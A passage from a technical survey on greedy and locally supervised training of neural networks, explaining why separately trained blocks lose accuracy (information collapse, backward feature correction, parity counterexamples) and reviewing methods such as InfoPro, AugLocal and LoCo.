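In the 1 × 12 row, gradients flow through the whole network, so the training isn't local. The seven-point accuracy difference between this row and ordinary backpropagation therefore comes from the Forward-Forward loss and its set-up. The other 26 points of the gap depend on how far gradients can travel. Low diversity in the error signals can't explain all 26 points, because accuracy rises by 14 points between blocks of two layers and blocks of four, while the number of directions in the error signals stays at about five.

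Wu and colleagues got a similar result on a smaller network. They changed each weight update so that it had equal strength in all its directions, without changing its overall size. Forward-Forward improved from 47.4% to 57.7%, and backpropagation from 77.6% to 79.0%. The more varied updates therefore narrowed the gap from about 30 percentage points to 21.

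## Why layers trained alone lose accuracy

Cutting a network into more blocks usually makes it less accurate, even when the finished network has the same layers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, measured the effect on ResNet-32, a 32-layer residual network. They cut it into blocks of equal depth and gave each block a simple head that averages each feature map over the whole image and passes the averages to a linear classifier. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that the last block misclassified.

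| Blocks | 1 (end-to-end) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error (%) | 7.37 | 10.30 | 16.07 | 21.19 | 24.59 |

When ResNet-32 is split into 16 blocks of about two layers each, the error more than triples. This is a large loss even for local training. Sakamoto and Sato lost less than five points when they cut ResNet-18 into ten blocks. ResNet-32 is much narrower, with only 16 feature maps in its early layers, so an early head's scores for ten classes must be computed from just 16 averages. The size of the loss therefore depends on the network and its heads. It isn't obvious why there should be any loss, since every block learns from the correct labels and every later block can build on the earlier ones.

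### Easier to classify, but less informative

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, greedy training produced better early features, which led to a worse final classifier. They froze the trained networks and fitted a linear probe to every layer. After the first block or two, the classes were far easier to separate in the greedily trained networks than in the end-to-end one. The greedy networks hardly improved in later layers, while the end-to-end network improved throughout, gained most in its later layers, and finished ahead.

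A linear probe only measures what a linear classifier can read directly. To find out what else a layer's activity contained, Wang and colleagues estimated two kinds of mutual information. For an image $x$, its label $y$ and a layer's activity $h$, these are

$$I(h,x) = H(x) - H(x \mid h), \qquad I(h,y) = H(y) - H(y \mid h).$$

$H(x)$ is the uncertainty about the image $x$, in bits, and $H(x \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the layer's output $h$ is known. Their difference, $I(h; x)$, measures all the information the layer retains about the image, while $I(h; y)$ measures only the information it retains about the image's class $y$.

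Neither $I(h,x)$ nor $I(h,y)$ can be computed directly for real images, so Wang and colleagues trained extra networks to estimate them. For $I(h,x)$, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the image from $h$ alone. A smaller reconstruction error meant that $h$ contained more information about the image. For $I(h,y)$, they trained a convolutional network to predict the class from $h$. With ten equally common classes, $H(y)$ is 3.32 bits, so if this network had an average cross-entropy of 0.5 bits, $h$ would contain at least 2.82 bits of information about the class.

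In the end-to-end network, information about the label stayed level from the first layer to the last, while information about the image fell gradually as the network discarded details, such as background and weather, that don't affect the class. In the greedy networks, both dropped sharply within the first few blocks.

Later blocks can't reverse such a loss. Each block receives only the output of the block before it, so the information about the label can stay the same or fall, but never rise:

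$$I(x,y) \ge I(h_1,y) \ge I(h_2,y) \ge \dots \ge I(h_K,y).$$

Wang and colleagues call their explanation the information collapse hypothesis. A short early block can't extract everything in an image that bears on its class. Greedy training makes it keep what its own head can use and drop the rest, including information that a deeper network could have used. The early layers of an end-to-end network are just as limited, but Wang and colleagues suggest that they avoid much of the damage by keeping more of everything, relevant or not. (This differs from the collapse in deep Forward-Forward networks, where different images produce increasingly similar activities.)

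A made-up example shows how layers trained alone can lose accuracy. Each input has three signs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each +1 or −1. The label is the product $bc$, and $a$ agrees with the label 80% of the time. The first block can pass on only two of the three signs.

If the block passes on $b$ and $c$, a linear head trained with cross-entropy can do no better than give both labels even odds, because neither sign alone is related to their product, so the local loss is 1 bit. If the block passes on $a$ and $b$, the loss falls to 0.72 bits. Greedy training therefore keeps $a$ and drops $b$ or $c$. This leaves only 0.28 bits of information about the label, and no later block can be right more than 80% of the time. Joint training can keep $b$ and $c$, which together contain the full 1 bit, and the next block can multiply them to get every label right.

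The estimates for real networks measure only how much information a particular extra network recovered after a particular amount of training, so they may miss information that a layer has scrambled but not destroyed. Sakamoto and Sato add that the true value of $I(h,x)$ can be infinite and that it is difficult to estimate when $h$ has many dimensions. In practice, though, information that a trained convolutional network can't recover is unlikely to help the upper layers either.

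### Retraining the upper layers

Sakamoto and Sato tested the hypothesis without estimating any information. They trained a ResNet-50 locally on CIFAR-10 with linear heads and found the point where linear-probe accuracy stopped rising. Then they retrained everything above that point end to end. If the lower layers still contained useful information that the upper layers had not used, accuracy should have risen substantially.

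Retraining raised test accuracy from 89.9% to 90.8%. The same network trained end to end from the start reached 94.8%, so retraining recovered less than a fifth of the gap. Both the local and the end-to-end network separated the training images perfectly, but the end-to-end network generalized better to new images.

Sakamoto and Sato also compared layers using the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence that is easier to estimate than mutual information. Roughly, HSIC is large when images that are close together in one representation are also close together in another. The end-to-end network's middle layers depended more strongly on the label than the local network's did, even though the classes were harder to separate in the end-to-end network's middle layers.

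The layers of deep networks trained end to end also behaved differently from one another. The middle layers compressed their input, while the last layer kept a high HSIC value. In the locally trained networks, compression was uniform across the layers. Sakamoto and Sato call the end-to-end pattern layer-role differentiation. Local training gives every layer the same task, so there is little reason for their roles to differ.

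Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, ran a more detailed retraining test on CIFAR-100 with a wide 34-layer residual network. In the first stage, they trained only the first 9 or the first 21 convolutional layers. They then added the remaining layers and trained those together with some of the upper layers from the first stage. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Layers trained in the second stage | Lower part of 9 layers | Lower part of 21 layers |
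|---|---|---|
| None (lower part used alone) | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| New layers only | 69.8 | 76.1 |
| New layers and top 2 of the lower part | 72.3 | 75.8 |
| New layers and top 4 | 76.2 | 75.9 |
| New layers and top 6 | 78.6 | 76.8 |
| New layers and top 8 | 79.9 | 77.6 |
| All layers | 79.3 | 79.1 |

Backpropagation trained the layers of each lower part together, so each part is in effect one large block. Yet stacking the rest of the network on nine frozen layers added only 2.5 points, and the other ten came from unfreezing those layers. When the lower part had 21 layers, retraining its top eight still left the network 1.5 points short. A layer's features therefore depend on layers far above it.

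The lower layers didn't have to change much. The average correlation between a neuron's weights before and after joint training was above 0.9, whereas the correlation with its random starting weights was at most 0.13. The lower layers had already learned roughly the right features, and small corrections to them raised accuracy by up to ten points.

### A first layer that learns the wrong features

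Allen-Zhu and Li explain these corrections using networks in which each neuron squares its input. Every additional layer can double the degree of the polynomial that the network computes. If the network starts from the squares of the inputs, the first trainable layer produces polynomials of degree 4 and the next produces polynomials of degree 8. The network's answer is the sum of what its layers produce. Suppose it has to learn

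$$f(x) = u + 0.1\,(u + x_3^2)^2, \qquad \text{where } u = x_1^4 + 2x_2^4.$$

The efficient solution is for the first layer to compute $u$ and for the second to add $x_3^2$ and square the sum. The second layer receives $x_3^2$ through a connection that bypasses the first. Each layer then only has to learn a quadratic function of its inputs. Without the intermediate step, the task is to learn a polynomial of degree 8 all at once.

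Now train the first layer alone. It can't represent the second term of $f$ in full, but that term still counts in its loss. The layer therefore moves towards the polynomial of degree 4 that comes closest to all of $f$, which is generally not $u$. Expanding the second term shows why:

$$0.1\,(u + x_3^2)^2 = 0.1\,u^2 + 0.2\,u\,x_3^2 + 0.1\,x_3^4.$$

The piece $0.1\,x_3^4$ has degree 4, so the layer can fit it exactly, and $x_3$ enters its features. The piece $0.2\,u\,x_3^2$ has degree 6, so the layer approximates it with products such as $x_1^2 x_3^2$. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the best polynomial of degree 4 contains the terms $14.4\,x_1^2 x_2^2$, $1.2\,x_1^2 x_3^2$ and $2.4\,x_2^2 x_3^2$, none of which is part of $u$. Allen-Zhu and Li use a simpler illustration, in which the layer learns

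$$(x_1^2 + \sqrt{0.1}\,x_3^2)^2 + 2x_2^4.$$

The first neuron should depend only on $x_1$, but it now also depends on $x_3$. Training this layer alone for longer won't remove the error, because the error lowers the local loss. If the layer is then frozen, the second layer has to build $(u + x_3^2)^2$ from a version of $u$ contaminated by $x_3$, and the error can pass to later layers.

When both layers train together, the second layer starts to fit the term $0.1\,(u + x_3^2)^2$, and it can fit most of this term even with an imperfect $u$. The first layer now learns from the whole network's error, which no longer contains most of that term. Including $x_3$ in the first neuron no longer lowers the loss, so gradient descent removes it. The improved $u$ then lets the second layer fit its term more closely. Allen-Zhu and Li call this process backward feature correction.

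A second example shows how quickly the errors can shrink. The target is

$$x_1^4 + x_2^4 + \alpha\left( (x_1^4 + x_3)^2 + (x_2^4 + x_4)^2 \right)$$

for some small $\alpha$. For certain input distributions, a first layer trained alone learns $(x_1^2 + \alpha x_3^2)^2$ where it should learn $x_1^4$, an error of size $\alpha$. The next layer uses this feature inside a term that is itself multiplied by $\alpha$, so it misses that term by only about $\alpha^2$. Nothing larger than this remains for the first layer to overfit, and its own error falls to about $\alpha^2$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the error drops from 0.1 to 0.01, and the process continues until the error is as small as desired.

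This argument depends on $\alpha$ being small, meaning that higher layers contribute less to the answer than lower ones. Allen-Zhu and Li call this difference the information gap, and they find something similar in photographs. A network with two hidden layers classified more than 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while going from seven layers to eight added less than one percentage point.

The same target shows another way for a layer to go wrong, even when it fits its part of the task perfectly:

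$$x_1^4 + x_2^4 = \tfrac{1}{5}(x_1^2 + 2x_2^2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{5}(2x_1^2 - x_2^2)^2.$$

A layer with two neurons could compute the two features on either side of this equation with the same local loss. But if it computes the two on the right, no quadratic function of them, $x_3$ and $x_4$ produces the term that the next layer has to fit. Allen-Zhu and Li avoid this problem by making the layer wider than the task requires. Its random starting weights then lead to many different mixtures of $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, which the next layer can combine to fit the term.

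Backward feature correction is a different explanation from information collapse. In the polynomial example, the second layer still receives the squared inputs through the bypass, so no information is missing, but the first layer's features are the wrong ones to build on. A local loss that rewards blocks for preserving information, such as InfoPro's, would not necessarily remove $x_3$ from the first neuron.

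### What has been proved about the polynomials

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that joint training can learn a large class of such functions. The examples and time required grow only as a power of the number of inputs $d$, provided the number of layers grows very slowly with $d$. The theorem covers a modified form of stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of updating weights after each small batch of examples. This version starts training the layers one at a time from the bottom up, but the lower layers keep learning after the upper ones start.

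They also prove that several simpler methods are inefficient on these functions, including kernel methods, regression on any fixed set of features, and two-layer networks, even those with activation functions of degree up to $2^L$, where $L$ is the depth of the target. All of these methods need $d^{\Omega(2^L)}$ examples or steps to reach even modest accuracy, so the exponent doubles with each additional layer.

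None of these lower bounds applies to layer-wise training. Allen-Zhu and Li don't believe it can learn these functions in polynomial time, because it lacks backward correction. They support this view with the examples above and with experiments in which layer-wise training stopped improving test accuracy after the third layer in VGG and wide residual networks of moderate width.

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, cite the earlier paper for "an example where layerwise training fails". However, the earlier paper gives good reasons to expect failure but doesn't prove it.

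Allen-Zhu and Li make this claim only about layers trained with nothing but a linear output above them. They explicitly exclude the deeper heads that Belilovsky and colleagues used on ImageNet, because a head with hidden layers can fit some of the complex part of the task and so correct the layer below it. This may be one reason deeper heads raised ImageNet accuracy so much.

### A task with no local signal

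It is easy to prove that greedy training fails on sparse parities, a task studied in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022). Each input is a list of $n$ random signs. The label is the product of $k$ of them, and the network isn't given their positions.

Parities are difficult because the product of only some of the relevant signs predicts the label no better than chance. Suppose the label is $x_1x_2x_3x_4$. Multiplying it by $x_1x_2x_3$ leaves $x_4$, which averages to zero over random inputs, so $x_1x_2x_3$ is uncorrelated with the label. The same is true of the product of any other wrong set of signs.

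The counterexample, which Barak and colleagues give in an appendix, again uses neurons that square their inputs. Two hidden layers are enough to compute this label. In the first layer, two neurons compute

$$(x_1 + x_2)^2 = 2 + 2x_1x_2, \qquad (x_3 + x_4)^2 = 2 + 2x_3x_4.$$

A neuron in the next layer adds these, subtracts 4 and squares the result:

$$(2x_1x_2 + 2x_3x_4)^2 = 8 + 8\,x_1x_2x_3x_4.$$

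This is 16 when the label is +1 and 0 when it is −1, so a threshold gives the answer.

Now train the first layer alone. Let a neuron compute $(w^{\top}x)^2$, and let the loss be the negative of the label times the neuron's output, which rewards any correlation between the two. The gradient for weight $w_i$ is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[ y \cdot 2\,(w^{\top}x)\,x_i \right] = -2 \sum_j w_j\, \mathbb{E}\left[ x_1x_2x_3x_4 \cdot x_j x_i \right] = 0.$$

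Each term multiplies the four relevant signs by $x_j x_i$. Two extra signs can cancel at most two of the four, so at least two remain and the average is zero. This holds for every $w$, not only at the start of training, so the gradient on a finite batch is only noise.

Other common losses don't help. For a label $y$ of ±1 and a score $s$, squared error and cross-entropy each equal a term that doesn't depend on the label plus a constant times $ys$. Since $ys$ averages to zero for any score this layer and a linear head can compute, the average loss is lowest when the head gives both labels even odds.

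When the layers train together, the gradient for the same weight has one more factor, the derivative of the network's output $\hat{y}$ with respect to the neuron's activity $h$:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[ y \cdot 2\,(w^{\top}x)\,x_i \cdot \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial h} \right].$$

Because the next layer squares a sum of activities, this factor contains the activities of the other neurons in the first layer. If one of these neurons includes even a weak $x_3x_4$ term, the expression contains $x_1x_2 \cdot x_3x_4$, which correlates with the label. The gradient is then no longer zero, so each neuron can learn its pair of signs using the activities of the others.

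Barak and colleagues checked that this works in practice. They trained networks with two hidden layers, the first with two neurons and the second with one, on parities of up to four signs out of 10, 20 or 30. All ten random starts reached 100% accuracy within 20,000 steps. Networks with three hidden layers learned parities of up to six signs within 50,000 steps, and a few parities of seven or eight signs within 500,000. As expected, networks failed when the parity had a higher degree than they could represent.

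The failure of greedy training on this example is proven, but the success of end-to-end training has been shown only in experiments on small problems. Barak and colleagues leave a proof of that success to future work, along with the question of whether real data contain anything similar. They present the example as a counterexample to Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's 2019 proposal that deep networks succeed only where shallow ones already do reasonably well.

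The example also depends on the squaring neurons. A layer with a linear head is a two-layer network, and in the same paper's main experiments, two-layer networks with ordinary neurons learned parities of two to four signs chosen from up to 30. Adding one squaring layer to the head would also remove the barrier for the four-sign parity, because the layer and its head could then form products of four signs. The gradient vanishes only when no function that the block and its head can compute together correlates with the label.

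### Hierarchies that greedy training can learn

Parities are an extreme case. In many hierarchical tasks, the label does correlate with simple features, and since 2025 several papers have proved that layer-wise training can learn some of these tasks efficiently.

In *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025) considered inputs with $d$ normally distributed entries. In their main example, the label depends on only $\sqrt{d}$ hidden directions in the input. The target function applies a cubic polynomial to the input's component along each direction, combines the results into one number $h$, and returns $\tanh(h)$, an S-shaped function of $h$.

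A three-layer network can reduce the problem in stages. The first layer finds the hidden directions and the second learns to compute $h$ from them, each with about $d^{1.5}$ examples. Only a curve in one variable then remains, which takes very few examples to learn. For $d = 1{,}000$, ignoring constants, the total is about 32,000 examples. A kernel method would need about a million to learn just the quadratic part of the function. A two-layer network can also find the directions, but it would need about $d^3$ examples, or a billion, to do better than a cubic approximation.

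Dandi and colleagues prove that this kind of staged learning occurs in a three-layer network trained one layer at a time, in order, without revisiting earlier layers. The theorem requires some technical conditions that $\tanh$ doesn't quite meet, so the figures for this example come from a less formal argument. In simulations, a network trained layer by layer with ordinary gradient descent began to learn at about the predicted number of examples and did better than a two-layer network.

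The proof requires the label to correlate with $h$ itself and the polynomial to have a quadratic part. The first condition fails if the label is the sign of a product of three hidden features, $h_1h_2h_3$. This label is again a parity, but of hidden features rather than input signs.

### Learning a grammar from labels alone

Ren and colleagues proved a similar result for networks of any depth. Their task is based on a grammar called a random hierarchy model. The label is a single symbol at the top. Rules replace each symbol with $s$ symbols on the level below, and this repeats for $L$ levels. Each symbol has $m$ alternative rules. The network receives only the bottom row of $s^L$ symbols and has to predict the label.

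The network trains from the bottom up, with one layer for each level of the grammar. Each layer learns to predict the label from the first group of $s$ symbols at its level, using a linear map on top of fixed random features. Its output therefore approximates the probability of each possible label given that group.

Groups that come from the same parent symbol always have the same label probabilities, because the label can influence a group only through its parent. The layer therefore gives them nearly the same output. In effect, it recovers the parent symbol even though it is never given that symbol, and the next layer can use these outputs as the symbols one level up.

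The layer also discards information, since its output no longer shows which of the alternative groups appeared. This kind of loss seems to be what damages the later layers of an image network, but it does no harm in this grammar because the label depends on the group only through its parent symbol.

The method works only if groups with different parents have noticeably different label probabilities. Ren and colleagues show that for randomly chosen rules, under certain conditions, the difference at level $l$ is of order $m^{-l/2}$ or larger. Detecting such a difference takes about $m^l$ examples, so learning all $L$ levels takes about $m^L$. With $m = 4$ rules per symbol, $s = 2$ symbols per rule and $L = 3$ levels, that is $4^3 = 64$ examples, leaving out constants and smaller factors. For shallow networks, the estimate is $m^{s^L}$, or $4^8 = 65{,}536$, based on heuristic arguments and experiments.

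### A parity with stepping stones

*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, by Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), comes closest to the parity counterexample. It covers functions in which every complex term can be built from simpler terms that also appear in the function. With four inputs and without the weights on each term, one example is

$$f(x) = x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_1x_2x_3x_4.$$

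The last term is the parity that greedy training could not learn. But $f$ also correlates with $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$, so a first layer trained alone can find both products, and the next layer only has to multiply them. Without the two simpler terms, the first layer's gradient would be zero again.

For $d$ inputs, the same construction ends with the product of all $d$, and the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of $d$, so 11 layers are enough for 1,024 inputs. Ren, Wang and Lee prove that layer-wise training learns these functions with a number of examples that grows as a power of $d$. They also prove that networks of any fixed depth, with smooth activation functions and limited weights, can't approximate these functions well once $d$ is large, so layer-wise training can make real use of depth.

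The proof uses an unusual network in which each layer forms all products of up to a fixed number of its inputs, adjusts their weights one at a time, and drops every product whose weight stays near zero. Ren, Wang and Lee show how to convert the trained network into a more ordinary one, but they leave the extension to end-to-end training and more standard architectures as an open problem.

### Which tasks greedy training can learn

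Ren, Dandi and colleagues list three conditions under which layer-wise training should work. The label must correlate with the lower-level features. This correlation must give a signal clean enough that a lower layer doesn't distort its features to fit higher-level parts of the task. Fitting that signal must also produce features the next layer can use.

Each failure above violates one of these conditions. In the pure parity, the label is uncorrelated with every lower-level feature. In Allen-Zhu and Li's polynomial, the correlation exists but isn't clean, because the first layer picks up $x_3$ while fitting a term it can't represent. The two-neuron layer that mixes $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ fits a clean signal perfectly but produces features that the next layer can't use. The grammar and the function with stepping stones meet all three conditions.

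The success of layer-wise training therefore depends on whether the label, without correction from later layers, leads each layer to learn the features that the next one needs. Ren, Dandi and colleagues offer their conditions as an informal guide. Meeting them should be enough for layer-wise training to succeed, but some tasks may be learnable without them.

Photographs appear to meet the first condition but not the second. Shallow networks already classify most CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the labels correlate with simple features. But Allen-Zhu and Li's retraining test on CIFAR-100 shows that even a block of nine layers, trained together, needs correction from the layers above. In this respect, photographs resemble the polynomial more than the parity or the grammar. This inference rests on only a few networks. It fits the larger gaps that Wu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet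 than on CIFAR-10, because finer distinctions leave more of the task to the upper layers.

The network and how it trains also affect whether the signal is clean. Ren, Dandi and colleagues point out that a layer too limited to fit the higher-level part of a task can't overfit to it, so restricting a layer can sometimes make its features more useful to the next one.

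## Ways to make separately trained blocks cooperate

A greedily trained block's loss doesn't depend on later blocks, so the block can discard information they need or learn features they can't build on. Some methods keep the blocks fully isolated and change their size, loss or width. Others train each block using information from later blocks, such as their design, weights or an error signal.

### Fewer cuts and cheaper heads

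The simplest fix is to divide the network into fewer, longer blocks. Decoupled greedy learning, which Belilovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains blocks of any length simultaneously, each with its own prediction loss. Much of the work went into reducing the computation in the heads. A head with two convolutional layers needed twice as many arithmetic operations as the largest block in the network. Averaging the feature maps down to a smaller size before applying a few small layers reduced this to 4% of the block's operations, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 92.2% to 91.2%.

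With these lightweight heads, VGG-13 cut into four blocks reached 67.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 66.6% for end-to-end training. ResNet-152 cut into two blocks reached 74.5%, compared with 74.4% for end-to-end training. When VGG-13 was cut into ten blocks, most of them single layers, accuracy dropped to 64.4%.

All these networks trained on a shortened schedule, which seems to have favoured local training. *Scaling Supervised Local Learning with Augmented Auxiliary Networks* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reran the ten-block experiment with different settings. Decoupled greedy learning improved to 67.3% and end-to-end training to 71.6%, so the gap roughly doubled, from 2.2 points to 4.3.

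Belilovsky and colleagues also relaxed forward locking by putting a small store of recent outputs between neighbouring blocks, so a block can train on older outputs when the block below is late. In a five-layer network, accuracy stayed about the same when one layer ran about 1.2 times slower than the others, and fell only slightly at larger delays.

The positions of the cuts matter as well as their number. SEDONA, a 2021 method by Pyeon, Moon, Hahn and Kim, chooses the positions automatically. According to Ma and colleagues, it uses a differentiable search to decide where to divide the network and which of several hand-designed heads to give each block. A differentiable search replaces yes-or-no choices with adjustable numbers that gradient descent can optimize.

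An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that where a network is cut into blocks can affect its accuracy. They cut ResNet-110 into four blocks and measured an error on CIFAR-10 of 7.30% when the blocks had equal numbers of layers and 6.93% when they used equal amounts of memory, a difference only about twice the variation between runs. Early layers have larger feature maps and use more memory, so the second method makes the early blocks shorter and the later ones longer.

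### Rewarding a block for keeping information

InfoPro, short for information propagation, leaves the blocks isolated but makes their losses less greedy. Wang and colleagues designed it after measuring how much information early blocks lose. It is meant to make each block keep as much information about the image as possible while discarding information irrelevant to the label.

They call anything that affects the image but is independent of the label a nuisance, for instance the weather in a photograph of a car. Let $r^*$ be the nuisance about which the block's output $h$ contains the most information. The ideal loss is

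$$L = \alpha\left[ -I(h,x) + \beta\, I(r^*,h) \right].$$

The first term rewards information about the image $x$, and the second penalizes information about the nuisance. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of each.

Nobody can compute $r^*$ for real photographs, but the loss has an upper limit that doesn't contain it. The label $y$ and the nuisance are independent, and both can affect $h$ only through the image. The information in $h$ about the image must therefore be at least as large as its information about the two separately:

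$$I(h,x) \ge I(h,y) + I(r^*,h).$$

This means that $I(r^*,h)$ is at most $I(h,x) - I(h,y)$. Substituting that into the loss gives

$$L \le -\alpha(1-\beta)\, I(h,x) - \alpha\beta\, I(h,y).$$

Training lowers the right-hand side. Wang and colleagues prove that it exceeds the ideal loss by at most $\alpha\beta$ times the label information the block has lost, so it is a good substitute for the ideal loss as long as the block loses little of that information.

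Two heads estimate the remaining quantities. A decoder reconstructs the original image from $h$, and a smaller reconstruction error $R$ means more information about the image. A classifier predicts the label, and a smaller cross-entropy means more information about the label. The loss that the block actually minimizes is

$$\lambda_1 R(x \mid h) + \lambda_2\, \text{CrossEntropy}(y, q(h)),$$

where $q$ is the classifier and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ replace the earlier constants. With $\lambda_1 = 0$, this is decoupled greedy learning. In a second version, a contrastive loss that groups images by class replaces the cross-entropy.

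The earlier example with three signs shows a limit of this approach. The label was the product $bc$, but a linear head made the first block pass on $a$ and $b$. Passing on $b$ and $c$ leaves 0.72 bits of the input unknown, as does passing on $a$ and $b$, so the reconstruction term doesn't favor the pair that determines the label. A head with a hidden layer could multiply $b$ and $c$, and would make the block pass them on. Reconstruction helps when a block has room for more information than its classifier can use, but it doesn't determine which information to drop when there is too little room.

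On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-32 split into 16 blocks, replacing the linear heads with a stronger classifier (one convolutional and two fully connected layers) lowered the error from 24.6% to 16.2%. Adding the reconstruction term lowered it to 14.2%, and switching to the contrastive loss lowered it to 12.8%, compared with 7.4% for end-to-end training. The extra computation can't explain much of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues gave ResNet-110 with linear heads enough extra layers to match InfoPro's computation, its error with 16 blocks fell only from 18.9% to 17.4%, while InfoPro reached 9.9%.

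On ImageNet, InfoPro was slightly ahead of end-to-end training with two blocks and slightly behind with four. Training in two blocks took 6% to 12% longer than end-to-end training. Using many blocks slows training much more, since each one needs its own decoder. When Ma and colleagues applied InfoPro to ResNet-110 in 55 blocks, training on one machine took almost four times as long. Every block also needs access to the original image, and the balance between the two terms needs tuning. Early blocks do best with little weight on classification and later blocks with more.

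### Making each layer wider

Making layers wider might keep them from discarding too much information. In *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, Syon Mansur and Joel Zylberberg tested this with a four-layer convolutional network and the self-supervised Barlow Twins loss. They trained one version greedily, one layer at a time for 250 epochs each, and another end to end for 1,000 epochs. They measured feature quality by classifying each CIFAR-10 test image by a vote among the 200 training images with the most similar features.

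The table gives accuracy in per cent. The base network has 32, 64, 128 and 256 feature maps in its four layers, and the weight counts follow from these sizes.

| Width | Weights (millions) | End-to-end, constant learning rate | End-to-end, decaying learning rate | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.4 | 67.7 | 66.6 | 63.6 |
| 8× | 25 | 77.3 | 77.9 | 75.4 |
| 16× | 99 | 77.8 | 77.9 | 77.0 |
| 32× | 396 | 75.4 | 77.1 | 78.3 |

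At the largest width, greedy training beat end-to-end training by 2.9 points and was ahead with all three random seeds. More than half of that lead came from a decline in the end-to-end network's accuracy during training. In one run, its accuracy peaked at 77.4% after 260 epochs and then fell by two points, although its training loss ended lower than the greedy network's. The Barlow Twins loss doesn't use class labels, and past a certain point, lowering it no longer helped classification. Letting the learning rate decay removed much of the decline and reduced greedy training's lead to 1.2 points.

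The comparison otherwise favored end-to-end training, because Mansur and Zylberberg chose all the settings to suit it. However, they chose them at widths of 1× and 8×, so the settings may not suit the widest network. With the SimCLR loss, greedy training came within half a point of end-to-end training at 32× but never overtook it. In an eight-layer network, greedy training nearly caught up at 16×, but end-to-end training still reached a higher peak accuracy during training.

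Width clearly helps greedy training more than it helps end-to-end training, but it is an inefficient fix because the number of weights grows with the square of the width. The 32× greedy network has 16 times as many weights as the 8× end-to-end network trained with a decaying learning rate, but is only 0.4 points more accurate.

### Heads that copy the design of later layers

A local head stands in for the rest of the network, so it may help to make the two alike. Ma and colleagues introduced AugLocal, which builds each head from the same kinds of layers that follow the block in the real network, picked at even intervals. In ResNet-110, which has 55 units of about two layers each, the head on the first unit might copy the structure of units 12, 23, 33, 44 and 55, followed by the usual classifier. Heads on later units are shorter because less of the network remains after them.

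The head copies only the design. Its own weights start at random and learn from the local loss, so during training the blocks exchange only the activations passed forward.

With ResNet-110 split into 55 blocks, decoupled greedy learning reached 85.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and InfoPro reached 87.0%. AugLocal reached 91.0% with one copied unit per head and 94.0% with up to five, compared with 94.6% for end-to-end training. On ImageNet, AugLocal reached 76.7% with a ResNet-101 split into 34 blocks, compared with 77.3% for end-to-end training. No other ImageNet result described so far has such a small gap with so many blocks.

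Longer heads explain part of the gain, but their design matters too. Ma and colleagues enlarged the other methods' heads to use about as much computation as AugLocal's longest ones. Decoupled greedy learning then reached 90.0% and InfoPro 92.1%. AugLocal's remaining lead seems to come largely from copying how the real network shrinks its feature maps and increases their number. When Ma and colleagues replaced the copied units in the early and middle heads with repeated units that did not widen, accuracy fell by several points.

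With its longest heads, AugLocal needs about 4.5 times as many operations per image as end-to-end training, and training on one machine took about three times as long. In theory, AugLocal would be much faster than end-to-end training if all the blocks ran in parallel, because the error travels back through only a few units. Ma and colleagues leave a parallel implementation to future work.

### Borrowing the next block's weights

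Su, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Momentum Auxiliary Network for Supervised Local Learning*, went a step further and copied weights. Each head contains a layer of the same form as the first layer of the next block. After every gradient step, the method moves that layer's weights $\gamma_j$ slightly towards the real ones, $\theta_{j+1}$:

$$\gamma_j \leftarrow 0.995\,\gamma_j + 0.005\,\theta_{j+1}.$$

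If nothing else changed, this update would halve the difference between the head's weights and the next block's about every 138 steps. The head therefore follows the next block slowly, and the current block trains against a rough approximation of how its output will be processed. No error is passed back between blocks, and a block doesn't have to wait for the next one to process the same images. Because neighbouring blocks learn different features, the borrowed weights don't fit perfectly, so Su and colleagues add a trainable bias to compensate.

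A ResNet-32 split into 16 blocks and trained with decoupled greedy learning had an error of 14.1% on CIFAR-10. Directly using the next layer's current weights reduced the error to 12.9%. Using weights that slowly follow the next layer's instead reduced it to 11.1%, and adding the trainable bias reduced it to 9.1%, compared with 6.4% for end-to-end training.

The bias, which passes no information between blocks, accounts for two of the five points gained. It is also unclear how much the borrowed weights matter. When Ma and colleagues trained the same network with nearly identical settings, AugLocal's shortest heads, which have one copied unit and ordinary trained weights, gave an error of 8.9%. A suitable layer in the head may be enough, whether or not its weights come from the next block.

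Su and colleagues report that ImageNet accuracy for VGG-13, split into ten blocks, rose from 64.4% with decoupled greedy learning to 68.0% with their method. The 64.4% matches the result Belilovsky and colleagues got with a shortened training schedule, but Ma and colleagues reached 67.3% with decoupled greedy learning alone. Much of the 3.6-point gain may therefore come from better training.

### Letting errors cross one boundary

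The most direct way to train a block to suit the next one is to send it some of the next block's error. *LoCo* does this with overlapping blocks. It divides ResNet-50 into four stages and trains them in pairs (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4), each with its own self-supervised loss. Stages 2 and 3 each belong to two pairs and receive errors from both. A change in stage 4 can eventually influence stage 1, because it alters what stage 3 learns, which alters what stage 2 learns.

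After 800 epochs of training on ImageNet, the overlapping network reached 69.5% accuracy with a linear probe, compared with 69.8% for end-to-end training with the same kind of loss and 64.7% for four isolated stages. The forward pass takes no more computation than usual, but the middle stages need two backward passes. The error from each loss also travels back through half the stages of the network, up to about 30 convolutional layers.

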